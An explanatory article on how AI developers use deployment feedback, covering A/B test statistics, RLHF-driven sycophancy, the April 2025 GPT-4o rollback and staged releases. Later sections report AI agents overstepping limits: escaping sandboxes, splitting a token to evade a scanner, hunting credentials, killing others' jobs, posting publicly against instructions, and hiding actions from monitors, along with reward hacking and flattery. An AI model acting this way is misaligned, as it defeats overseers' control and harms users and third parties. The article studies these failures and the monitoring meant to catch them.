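# How AI developers learn from real-world use, and which feedback changes their decisions

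## What counts as learning from deployment?

Learning from deployment means using information about an AI model's real-world use to decide what to change in the model, the product around it or the rules that govern it. Deployment here means making a model available for real work, whether to the public, selected customers or the developer's own staff. Developers include OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. Their products run on large language models, which are trained on enormous collections of text and can write, answer questions and increasingly carry out tasks on a computer. Developers test these models before release, but users ask for things no tester thought of, so developers discover some faults only once people are relying on the model.

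Developers get this information by several routes, including user ratings, complaints, automated summaries of conversations, investigations of abuse, press reports and lawsuits. A feedback channel is a route that regularly reaches people who can change something. Companies often announce that they have learned from these channels. It is harder to show that a particular piece of feedback changed a particular decision, and it helps to know first what can be changed.

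### The parts a developer can change

A language model's weights, a very large set of numbers, largely determine how it responds. Retraining adjusts these weights, for instance by using examples of better answers or a reward signal, which is a score that makes some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. This is the deepest change a developer can make to a model, but it is hard to target precisely. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a commentary on its published rules for model behaviour, that training can teach a model things the company never intended.

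Developers also have quicker options than retraining the model. They can add a line to the system prompt, the written instructions placed before every conversation and usually hidden from the user, without any training. Classifiers are automated detectors that label a message, conversation or account, for example as likely misuse, so that the developer can block it or send it to a human reviewer. OpenAI uses both purpose-built moderation models and its general models for this. Product settings control things like whether a chatbot remembers past chats and which model answers by default. Access limits cap how much a customer can use or exclude some people entirely. A developer whose chatbot gives reckless medical advice could retrain the model, add a sentence to the system prompt, put a classifier in front of medical questions or bar minors. These remedies differ greatly in cost and side effects.

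Outsiders see only the combined result. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none lets outsiders confirm that the system now answering is the one the company tested. Seven of the nine also run a consumer chatbot, and none of the seven discloses exactly which version it uses. Model names don't reliably identify versions either. The Chinese developer DeepSeek sells access to programmers under the name deepseek-chat, which it kept through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Abraham and Bucknall may have missed internal controls, because one person did the scoring and they worked from public documents and ordinary customer access, which is usually all a regulator or journalist would have had.

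### From a problem to a decision

A company has learned from feedback only after seven steps. A problem occurs, a person or system records it, and somebody notices the record. Somebody then works out the cause, and the finding reaches a person with the authority to act. That person decides differently because of it, and somebody checks that the change worked.

Suppose that after an update, a chatbot begins telling Spanish-speaking tenants that a landlord may always keep the deposit. Most of them believe it and don't complain, so the only record is forty thumbs-down clicks among several million. An analyst who reads Spanish happens to sort that week's clicks by language and notices the error. Everyone suspects the newly retrained model, but an engineer traces the error to an instruction in the system prompt to give short, confident answers. She has no authority to change the instruction, so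 the product manager who added it because users liked the effect removes it. The engineer then asks the chatbot the forty questions again and monitors Spanish complaints for two weeks.

Any of these steps can fail, and outsiders can't tell which one did. A tenant who still gets the wrong answer in December doesn't know whether nobody looked at the clicks, the engineer blamed the wrong component, or the manager read her report and kept the line. The last step is the easiest to skip because a drop in complaints seems like proof that the change worked, though it may only mean that the people who complained have left.

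OpenAI acknowledged a problem in the middle of the sequence in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), an early account of its experience. It wrote that it had been slower to address some misuse where it had no clear policy. Staff had evidence of a problem but no rule for how to respond.

### Decision traces

A decision trace is documented evidence that links a piece of feedback to a specific decision, such as withdrawing an update, adding a safeguard or cancelling a release. The quality of these traces varies widely.

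A trace of learning from deployment is strong when the company names the feedback as the cause of a change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example. During limited internal use, a model built to work alone for very long periods did things that existing tests had not caught. In one internal test, it posted its results on a public website although its instructions were to post them only on the company's own message system. OpenAI says it paused access because of incidents like this. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, and built a monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work and can halt it. Before restoring limited access, it replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards.

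All seven steps appear in that account, but the evidence for the seventh is thin. OpenAI writes that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were of low severity. It gives no counts, describes the set of replays as small and admits that a replay does not reproduce the original situation exactly. The account doesn't mention anyone outside the company checking the result. A strong trace shows that a company has tied a decision to a piece of feedback specifically enough for others to dispute the connection, but the company can still be wrong and its remedy can still fail.

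A trace is circumstantial when the timing fits but the company states no cause. For example, users complain about a behaviour in March and it stops in April. This is weaker evidence than it looks because developers change their systems so often. DeepSeek made ten releases in nineteen months, or about one every eight weeks, so an update would have soon followed a complaint made on almost any date. The inference that the complaint caused the change is stronger when the change is narrow and closely matches the complaint, or when the developer had defended the old behaviour until then.

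A company's statement that it learned from deployment is weak evidence that it did. In the commentary on its behaviour rules, OpenAI says that "many changes" to them came from public feedback, but the passage doesn't link any particular change to a particular comment. The claim may well be true, but a reader can't test it. In an older statement on safety, OpenAI is even vaguer, saying that early releases "helped us bring various stakeholders into the conversation" without naming any decision.

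How far a change reaches is separate from how well the evidence supports it. A rollback, which withdraws an update and restores the earlier version, removes a fault but leaves in place whatever rule let it through. When OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which had made ChatGPT flatter its users, it also said that it would from then on treat problems of personality and behaviour as "launch-blocking", a phrase Willison (2025) quoted on his blog. This changes the rule, but is much harder to confirm than the rollback, because any user can see that the flattery has gone, while the new rule takes effect in meetings about the next launch.

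Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, described an earlier rule change in a New York Times essay that DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*. A customer was running a text-based role-playing game on OpenAI's model. One analysis found more than 30 percent of players' conversations to be "explicitly lewd". Some involved children, and the model had sometimes introduced the sexual content itself. After months of debate, OpenAI prohibited erotic uses of its models. Adler explicitly attributes the ban to these findings. As a critic who has left the company, he has little reason to flatter it, though he is also describing his own team's work. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company would allow erotic content for verified adults.

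### The argument over releasing early

OpenAI has a policy of learning from use, which it calls iterative deployment. It releases successive models and uses the lessons from each to improve the next. The practice goes back to GPT-2, an early language model that came in four sizes. OpenAI released the smallest in February 2019 and held back the others because it feared misuse. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI planned to use findings from the smaller models to decide how to handle the larger ones.

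OpenAI's account from March 2022, when it had almost two years of experience with paying customers, gives the policy its best historical support. The company wrote that real use had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone". In its main example, it had prepared for influence operations, meaning organised attempts to sway public opinion with misleading political text. It stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, but their purposes were far more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies. To guard against influence operations, OpenAI had also capped the length of the text its model could produce, because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A pilot study with longer outputs then showed that the cap had little effect on violations, and the company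 came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. It also wrote that existing academic tests often failed to reflect the misuse it saw in practice.

OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, explains the reasoning behind learning from deployment. OpenAI once expected a sudden jump from toy systems to world-changing ones, which would have justified extreme caution with each new model. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On this view, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety", and early release also gives society time to adapt.

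The argument depends on the next model resembling the last. OpenAI partly acknowledges this limit, calling lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for later ones. It also allows that some future risks may be unacceptable whatever the benefits, in which case it might restrict a model to trusted users or release only tools that the model had helped to make. The long-running model of 2026 can be used as evidence for or against the argument. Because the model was new, it failed in new ways, and experience with its predecessors had not produced tests that caught these failures. OpenAI took this as support for learning from deployment, concluding that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that limited, closely watched use must fill the gap.

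Critics object that learning from deployment harms the people developers learn from. Players of the role-playing game kept encountering violent and sexual material while OpenAI debated what to do. Philosophers of technology had worked on this problem well before chatbots. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment and judging it by the principles that govern research on human subjects: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and be just. Chatbot users have probably agreed only to terms of service, unlike patients in a drug trial, who know that it is a trial and have agreed to take part.

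Most releases would also make poor experiments. *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* gives two reasons for treating a new technology as an experiment, which also serve as conditions for one. Somebody must monitor the effects closely, or nobody learns anything, and it must be possible to stop. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can stop, at least in principle, but one that has released the weights cannot recall the copies. Even with good monitoring, a release to everyone at once leaves no comparison group, so the developer cannot tell what users would have done without it. A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one, provide that comparison but do not address consent.

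Limited release partly answers the objection, because fewer people bear the risk and the developer can react sooner. But a model's effects can still spread beyond the release. By the time OpenAI took down what its long-running model had posted publicly, other people had already copied the method, though this caused no harm.

Adler's essay makes a narrower and perhaps more damaging complaint, that OpenAI had not tested the withdrawn GPT-4o update for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers had known of the problem for years, and he says a check would have cost less than ten dollars in computing. Iterative deployment is a good defence for faults that nobody could have found beforehand, but using release to find other faults causes avoidable harm, much of it to users.

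### Why the published record is skewed

Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from developers, who decide what to publish. In 2022 OpenAI and other providers adopted the principle of publicly disclosing what they learn about safety and misuse. In an account published that year, OpenAI wrote that it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents. Adler, who co-wrote that account, was still asking the company for regular reports in late 2025, specifically on mental health.

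By then, OpenAI had released figures on how often ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis. Adler pointed out that they lacked the historical comparisons needed to show whether anything had improved. Georgetown Law (2025) found no detailed method and no commitment to regular updates, and noted OpenAI's warning that later measurements might not be comparable. Outsiders could learn from the figures that a problem existed, but they could not carry out the seventh step, checking whether the company's changes had helped.

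Broader surveys show a similar pattern. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored thirteen developers on how much they disclose and found an average of about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. They rewrote the criteria and added companies between the two editions, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The use of models after release and its effects were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five companies and six universities. By their keyword search, only 4 percent of the corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas of real use such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. The share for universities was only slightly higher, at 6 percent, which suggests that corporate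 reluctance is not the whole explanation. Academics cannot study usage logs and incident reports that companies keep internal. A count of papers also leaves out research that company staff do not publish.

Developers have even more freedom in what they disclose about models that only their own staff use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) leaves developers, for now, to decide what to publish and what to withhold. OpenAI's report on its long-running model is a disclosure about an internal model, and it describes a problem that was caught in time.

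Some former employees allege that the selection is deliberate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. WIRED later reported, citing four unnamed people, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope, a response also included in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. These accounts cite no documents supporting either allegation.

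The record would be skewed in the same direction even without this pressure. A company that acts on a complaint can announce the change, but if it reads the complaint and does nothing, the evidence stays in internal messages until a court orders their release or someone leaves and talks. Published cases will therefore overstate how often feedback leads to change. Unannounced fixes have the opposite effect, because a developer that corrects a fault without mentioning it leaves outsiders with as little evidence as one that ignores it. Eight of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined publish release notes, but only two explicitly flag changes that affect safety.

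## Do user ratings and A/B tests detect harmful changes to a model?

User ratings and A/B tests are good at detecting changes that users dislike, but much worse at detecting harmful changes that users enjoy. A developer weakens these checks further if it trains the model on the same ratings it uses for testing. OpenAI did this with an update to GPT-4o, which it released in April 2025 after users in its live test had liked it.

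Chatbot users rate answers by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or by choosing between two answers shown side by side. In an A/B test, a developer can compare ratings from users randomly assigned to the old or new version of a model. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the update. Developers can also use ratings as a reward signal. They train a reward model to predict which answers users will approve of, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

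### How large an A/B test has to be

The smaller the effect, the more users a test needs. A standard approximation gives the number in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the share of users who approve of the old version and p2 the share who approve of the new one. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between p1 and p2. To detect a rise in approval from 50 to 51 percent, the developer needs about 39,000 users per group.

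Suppose the same update also doubles the number of users whom the chatbot encourages to stop taking their medication, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Detecting that takes about 235,000 users per group. A test with 39,000 per group would include about four such users in the old group and eight in the new one, and chance often produces a gap like that. According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the April update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. At that scale, the doubling would affect another 50,000 people.

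Even 235,000 users per group is optimistic, because it assumes that the developer counts every case correctly. If its classifier catches all the real cases but wrongly flags 1 user in 1,000, each group needs about 1.8 million users. A larger test doesn't help if nobody has built a way to count the harm. A test that lasts a few days also misses harms that take weeks to develop, such as growing dependence on the chatbot.

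### What happens when developers train on ratings

Once a model has been trained towards high ratings, a good score in the next A/B test may show only that the training worked. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test in which this happened. The paper trained a reward model to predict when a user would leave a "Love" reaction on a message. It then randomly assigned users to chatbots trained with no weight, moderate weight or heavy weight on this prediction. Each version received at least a million prompts.

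The more weight the prediction had, the more Love reactions the chatbot received. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that the chatbot had started ending conversations unnecessarily. The problem was clearest in the most heavily trained version, which had won the test. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted.

Flattery can spread in the same way. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human preferences, makes the model agree more often with users' false beliefs. An idealised version of this training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. With gentle optimisation,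 agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn higher rewards on average than corrections. With strong optimisation, agreement can also become more common if a few agreeing answers earn exceptionally high rewards, even when corrections earn more on average.

Suppose that a user asserts something false and that the model, before training, agrees 20 percent of the time. Training then gives each agreeing answer a reward of 1 and each correction a reward of 0. Agreement rises to 40 percent with β at 1 and to 65 percent with β at 2, although the model's knowledge of the subject hasn't changed. If the model had agreed only 0.1 percent of the time before training, it would still agree less than 1 percent of the time with β at 2. The reward therefore increases agreement most on questions where the model already gave both answers fairly often.

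Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement higher than correction by adding a user's mistaken view to factual questions. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and more truthful on the rest, so human ratings can also train a model to correct people.

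The share for ChatGPT could be higher or lower, because these were not OpenAI's reward models. It might be higher because people who click a thumb in ChatGPT are rating answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes rewards more sycophantic, since a rater who shares the false belief will tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. They did not test this, but John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made the same point in a remark quoted in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025).

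Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty on agreeing with false beliefs. In the example above, the penalty is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. Applying the penalty requires a detector that can distinguish agreement from neutrality, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

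### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to make better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. The update included a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's postmortem of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that each major update combines many small changes to training that staff have first tested separately. Each change in this update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

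OpenAI gives no figures for how much weight it gave the clicks. Lambert, an AI researcher, thinks the new reward was probably too easy to over-optimise, since training a model on several rewards tends to optimise the simplest one.

In review, the combined model generally did well in offline evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published behaviour rules prohibited flattery. OpenAI also has experts talk to each new model before launch, which staff call a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model despite their doubts because users in the A/B test had responded well.

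The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users reported ChatGPT's responses, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collected some of them. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, Sam Altman said on Tuesday afternoon that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow.

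User feedback had helped cause the fault, but it also exposed it. A thumbs-up shows that one person liked one answer, whereas the people who complained that weekend were judging the chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Some tested it deliberately with bad ideas. When one user proposed opening a cafe that would serve soggy cereal, ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation for which Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

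### What the newspapers added

According to the investigation, OpenAI narrowed many candidate updates down to a handful and tried these on users before deciding which to launch. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the winning version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

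OpenAI partly confirms this. Its postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things the company's A/B tests measure, but does not say that return rates influenced this launch. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company watches whether users return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". Wong did not deny that return rates counted in HH's favour, but the claim that they did still depends on unnamed employees. Return rates are a weak measure because people may come back to a chatbot that flatters them as well as to one that is useful. In a study that OpenAI ran with MIT, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average.

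The two accounts also differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal test, but then OpenAI's postmortem left out the most specific warning its staff had given.

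Willison was surprised that OpenAI had not trained on thumbs data earlier, since it had collected the data for years. It had reportedly been training on another kind of user vote. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal report by Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), as reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, says that ChatGPT asked users to choose between two answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI used their choices to train GPT-4o. Early versions trained heavily on these choices barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

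The rollback fixed less than it seemed to. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Altman had posted that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. An A/B test normally compares a new version with the current one, so if the current version already flatters people, a developer can approve a series of small steps towards more flattery without any test showing how far the model has moved overall.

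Some respected people in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose. Lambert disagrees, and says that the people he knows who train models' behaviour don't have user retention "remotely on their radar". This is compatible with the newspaper reports, because the researchers who design the rewards may never think about retention, while the product managers who choose between the resulting models look at it every day.

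### Which promises did OpenAI keep?

OpenAI made a series of promises in its first statement and the later postmortem. Outsiders can check very few of them.

| Promise | Evidence since |
|---|---|
| Block launches over personality and other behaviour, even when A/B results look good | Neither newspaper investigation describes a launch that OpenAI stopped for this reason. |
| Give testers' judgement more weight | Only OpenAI's staff can observe this. |
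| Add an opt-in "alpha" test before some launches | Neither newspaper investigation mentions one. |
| Add sycophancy tests to the launch process and improve other evaluations | Outside experts found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health issues, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report. This fits the promise but does not show which tests OpenAI used to approve the launch. |
| Better measure whether models follow the published behaviour rules | In October 2025, OpenAI reported a 65 percent fall in responses that did not fully comply with its mental health guide, according to the report in Low. This is OpenAI's own measurement, on one subject. |
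| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Release notes are public, but a note reveals only the limitations that OpenAI chooses to mention. |
| Give long-term satisfaction more weight in training | OpenAI says it adjusted training so that user feedback would not become too powerful. The Journal's report gives no figures. |
| Let users choose between personalities | Kept. By November 2025, users could choose options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". |

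The promise that any user can confirm was also the easiest to reconcile with growth. The promises about launch decisions matter more, and they came under pressure within months. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

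In December, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff in a memo to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He gave the top position on LM Arena as an example of what to aim for. The Journal reported that Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on such signals. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. OpenAI had never promised to stop training on ratings, but it was again relying more on the kind of signal that had misled it in April, and outsiders had no way to check its safeguards.

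### Approval now and regret later

In its first statement on the April update, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Later research supports this diagnosis. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people in total, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

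The participants nevertheless found the sycophantic answers more trustworthy and said they were more likely to return to that model with similar questions (Stanford University, 2026). In the earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), they also rated those answers higher in quality. An A/B test that measured approval and return visits would probably have favoured the model that gave the worse advice, although the researchers did not track whether participants actually returned.

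Anthropic found a related pattern among Claude users, who gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that might distort their beliefs or values, or in which they handed over personal decisions, for example by having Claude write every message to a romantic interest. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) identified these conversations by applying automated classifiers to more than 500,000 rated interactions. Approval remained above average where users appeared to have adopted a false belief, but was well below average where they appeared to have acted on Claude's words against their own values, often with signs of regret.

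That last result is a problem for OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. If a developer waits a week before asking for a rating, it may hear from a user who regrets sending a message the chatbot wrote, but a user who still believes a conspiracy theory the chatbot endorsed will probably give it another thumbs-up. To detect that harm, the developer has to check whether the answer was true, which a satisfaction survey can't do.

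The evidence from Claude is limited because ratings from people who choose to click support few conclusions about ordinary users, and the researchers could not know how the same person would have rated a different answer. They also found that a more carefully built reward can do better than raw clicks. For 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers, they used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select from up to 32 answers. Selecting from more answers did not substantially change how often the chosen answer was disempowering.

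A/B tests are still worth running, because random assignment works just as well for comparing factual errors or users' later regret as for comparing approval. The developer has to choose those measures before the test begins and keep at least one out of training so that it remains an independent check.

### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it described as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested immediately. Some objected to the router, which decides which of two models answers each query. *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) treats the router as the central issue in the dispute. Other users missed GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said the model had helped them through anxiety and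 depression. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes a question session with Altman that quickly filled with complaints.

OpenAI relented in about a day. On Friday, Altman wrote that the company had "underestimated" how much people valued some qualities of GPT-4o, in a post reproduced in Digitpatrox's *ChatGPT-4o is coming back after massive GPT-5 backlash* (2025). He said that Plus subscribers could choose the model again. He announced its wider return the following Tuesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). VentureBeat reported that the model was back in the menu by default for all paying users and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

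This is strong evidence that feedback changed a decision, because Altman named the feedback that had changed his mind and any subscriber could confirm the result. In April, by contrast, OpenAI had launched an update even though its own testers had expressed doubts about it.

The protest was good evidence that OpenAI should not have removed GPT-4o without warning, because people had built habits around the model and some relied on it when they were distressed. The protest was much weaker evidence that the model was good for them. The users most attached to a flattering chatbot are likely to protest loudest when they lose it, while those it has harmed may be unable to say so. Families later sued OpenAI over deaths and delusions that they blamed on GPT-4o.

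Giving users time to adjust was therefore reasonable, but OpenAI chose a poor way to decide who should have access and for how long. It gave access to people who paid, which has no obvious connection to who could use the model safely. Roth reports in *OpenAI Reintroduces GPT-4o in ChatGPT After User Backlash Over GPT-5* that Altman also said the company would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep older models. High usage could mean that GPT-4o was helping people or that they had become dependent on it. OpenAI could have asked for volunteers among the people who wanted the model back, given it to a random half, and compared how both groups were doing several weeks later.

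## What does releasing a model in stages reveal?

A staged release gives a model to a small or selected group first, then widens access in steps. It is best at revealing faults that appear when people use the model for real work, and in recent cases the developer's own staff have found the most serious of these faults. It reveals much less about misuse, because developers choose early users they trust, and it easily misses rare or slow harms.

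### Why developers hold models back

Developers release models in stages to find faults while few people are exposed, to give defenders time to prepare, and to keep a dangerous capability from most users. Only fault-finding is mainly a way of learning about the model. Defenders can benefit from the extra time even if the developer learns nothing, and a restriction can last for years without anyone studying its effects.

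OpenAI had more than one of these aims when it released GPT-2 in 2019, smallest version first. Each stage released a different model, so OpenAI had to assume that what it saw with a smaller version would also hold for a larger, more capable one. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, calls GPT-2 harmless in hindsight but considers the concern reasonable at the time. Developers now more often keep the same model across stages and change who can use it.

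### Use by the developer's own staff

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new model as soon as its tests during training looked good. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour testing period before wide internal use, according to the system card, the safety report published with the model. During that period, only a small group could use the model while research and security teams ran about a dozen checks. The teams pressed it to steal its own weights, which it refused to do, and replayed a week of real coding requests from inside the company. They found no sign that it was pursuing goals of its own. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation to proceed, and the model went into wide internal use on 24 February.

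The gate missed the worst behaviour, and Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped everyone's similar jobs, despite a specific warning to be careful. Other versions searched computer memory for login credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. It adjusted the training several times with the incidents in mind, and says the final version still takes reckless shortcuts but has shown none of the severe behaviour. Anthropic explicitly links the incidents to the training changes, but outsiders have only its own account as evidence that the model improved.

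Anthropic's explanation for why its gate failed would apply to almost any short stage with restricted access. Much of the worst behaviour is rare, so staff need many transcripts to find it. A small group cannot try as wide a range of tasks as a whole company does, and a one-day deadline leads staff to focus on the most obvious faults. Automated tests also did not reproduce very long working sessions well.

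OpenAI had trouble with long sessions too. It paused internal access to its long-running model after incidents such as the model's unauthorised post on a public website. OpenAI reports that the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, where earlier models had given up. Another time, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two and reassembled it while its program was running, so the scanner never checked the whole token.

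Each of those steps could look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI's new monitor follows the entire session. The monitor still missed some things when OpenAI replayed earlier situations. In one, the model issued a command to end every process it had permission to kill, and only a timeout prevented the command from running. OpenAI judged this to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards, but it does not say how many sessions that covers.

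These cases also suggest that limiting a model to a small group of users may not limit how many people it affects. An agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer, can affect strangers while only staff are using it. During one test, a simulated user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape its sandbox. The model succeeded and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites. OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledges that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. By September 2026, OpenAI had introduced an alignment evaluation, a check for unauthorised or deceptive behaviour, that could block a model before staff used it.

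### Selected outside testers

Outside testers use a model for tasks that the developer's staff don't have, but a trial with few reported problems can be falsely reassuring. Some outside partners tried early versions of Mythos Preview, and none reported a serious incident. However, they probably made far fewer requests than Anthropic's staff. Anthropic also used an automated system to search internal transcripts for problems, while its finding about the partners relies on what they reported.

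If a fault occurs in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in n sessions is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction p of transcripts, a developer needs about 3/p transcripts. In fewer than one in a million transcripts from Anthropic's programming tool, the company's monitor found clear cases of early versions of the model hiding what they had done. Even at one in a million, a developer would need about three million transcripts, and a trial with 10,000 would have only a 1 percent chance of showing a case. The formula holds only if somebody recognises the fault and early users work in much the same way as later ones.

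Early users are often quite different from later ones. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic did this to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic's launch page, *Project Glasswing*, lists partners such as Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and describes the aim as a "head start" for defenders.

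The programme revealed more about how slowly people repair software than about faults in the model. The first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws by 22 May. Anthropic also scanned over a thousand open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated as serious. About 91 percent were real, and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. But maintainers had fixed only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic expected the number of fixes to rise because it was still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs.

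In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations and said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them, which closely matches the bottleneck it had just reported. Anthropic also predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many competitors would have similar models within six to twelve months. On that timeline, the head start would run out whether or not the repairs were finished.

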